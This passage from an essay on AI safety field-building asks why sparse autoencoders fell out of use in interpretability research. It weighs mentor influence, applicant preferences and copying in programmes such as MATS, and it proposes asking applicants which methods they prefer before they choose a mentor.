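SAEs declined even as the tools for using them improved. Newcomers in 2026 can download SAEs for more models than their predecessors could, and coding assistants make them easier to use. If convenience decided the method, SAEs should have become more common. Tools may have been necessary for the boom of 2024, but people still left the method once mentors had turned against it and published results were unfavorable.

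Applicants' preferences also don't seem to set the number of interpretability projects. MATS's interpretability mentors already turn down most of their applicants, so a modest change in what applicants want would barely affect how many people end up in the area. Such a change could matter more in governance at MATS, where mentors have been scarce and applicants may be too.

Copying is the hardest explanation to test. SAEs quickly became less popular, as one would expect if an information cascade had broken. But the evidence against them was fairly strong, and Nanda changed his mind at about the same time, so the decline doesn't show whether newcomers had been copying each other or doing what mentors asked. Mentors may also copy each other, in which case a cohort can converge on the same methods without any newcomer knowing what the others chose.

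The best explanation is that mentors decide which narrow topics newcomers work on, while the broad areas also depend on courses and on what attracts people to the field. This is a problem for programmes that try to diversify by area. By one MATS mentor's count, 11 of 39 mentors (28 per cent) worked on mechanistic interpretability in summer 2024, down from about 35 per cent the previous winter, yet SAE papers became dominant in that summer cohort.

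To prevent that, a programme would have to ask mentors every round which methods they plan to use, and choose some who disagree, because two mentors who disagreed about SAEs in 2024 might well agree now.

### What applicants wanted first

The most important missing evidence is what newcomers would have worked on before they saw what mentors wanted. Applications are a poor guide, because applicants write them for particular mentors. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025) recorded spending 22 hours on an unsuccessful application to MATS, 13 of them on forms for individual streams. Some streams asked for a project idea at that stage and others only after admission, but either way the applicant had already picked a mentor.

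Interpretability was the most popular area among MATS applicants in 2024, but we can't tell from this whether an applicant wanted to train SAEs, wanted to fit probes or had no method in mind. SPAR knows how many people applied to each project and could report the totals by tag. This would show demand among the projects on offer, though a famous mentor can attract applicants to a project on any topic.

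A programme would get a better record by asking applicants on the general application form, before they read about the streams, which method they would use if they could choose, and why. It could then compare the answers with the projects people ended up doing. Suppose 20 of 100 fellows name SAEs on the form, and 30 later do SAE projects, including 15 of the 20 who named them. The other 15 had wanted something else or had no preference, and the programme could ask them whether their mentor had persuaded them, assigned the project, or offered nothing closer to what they wanted.
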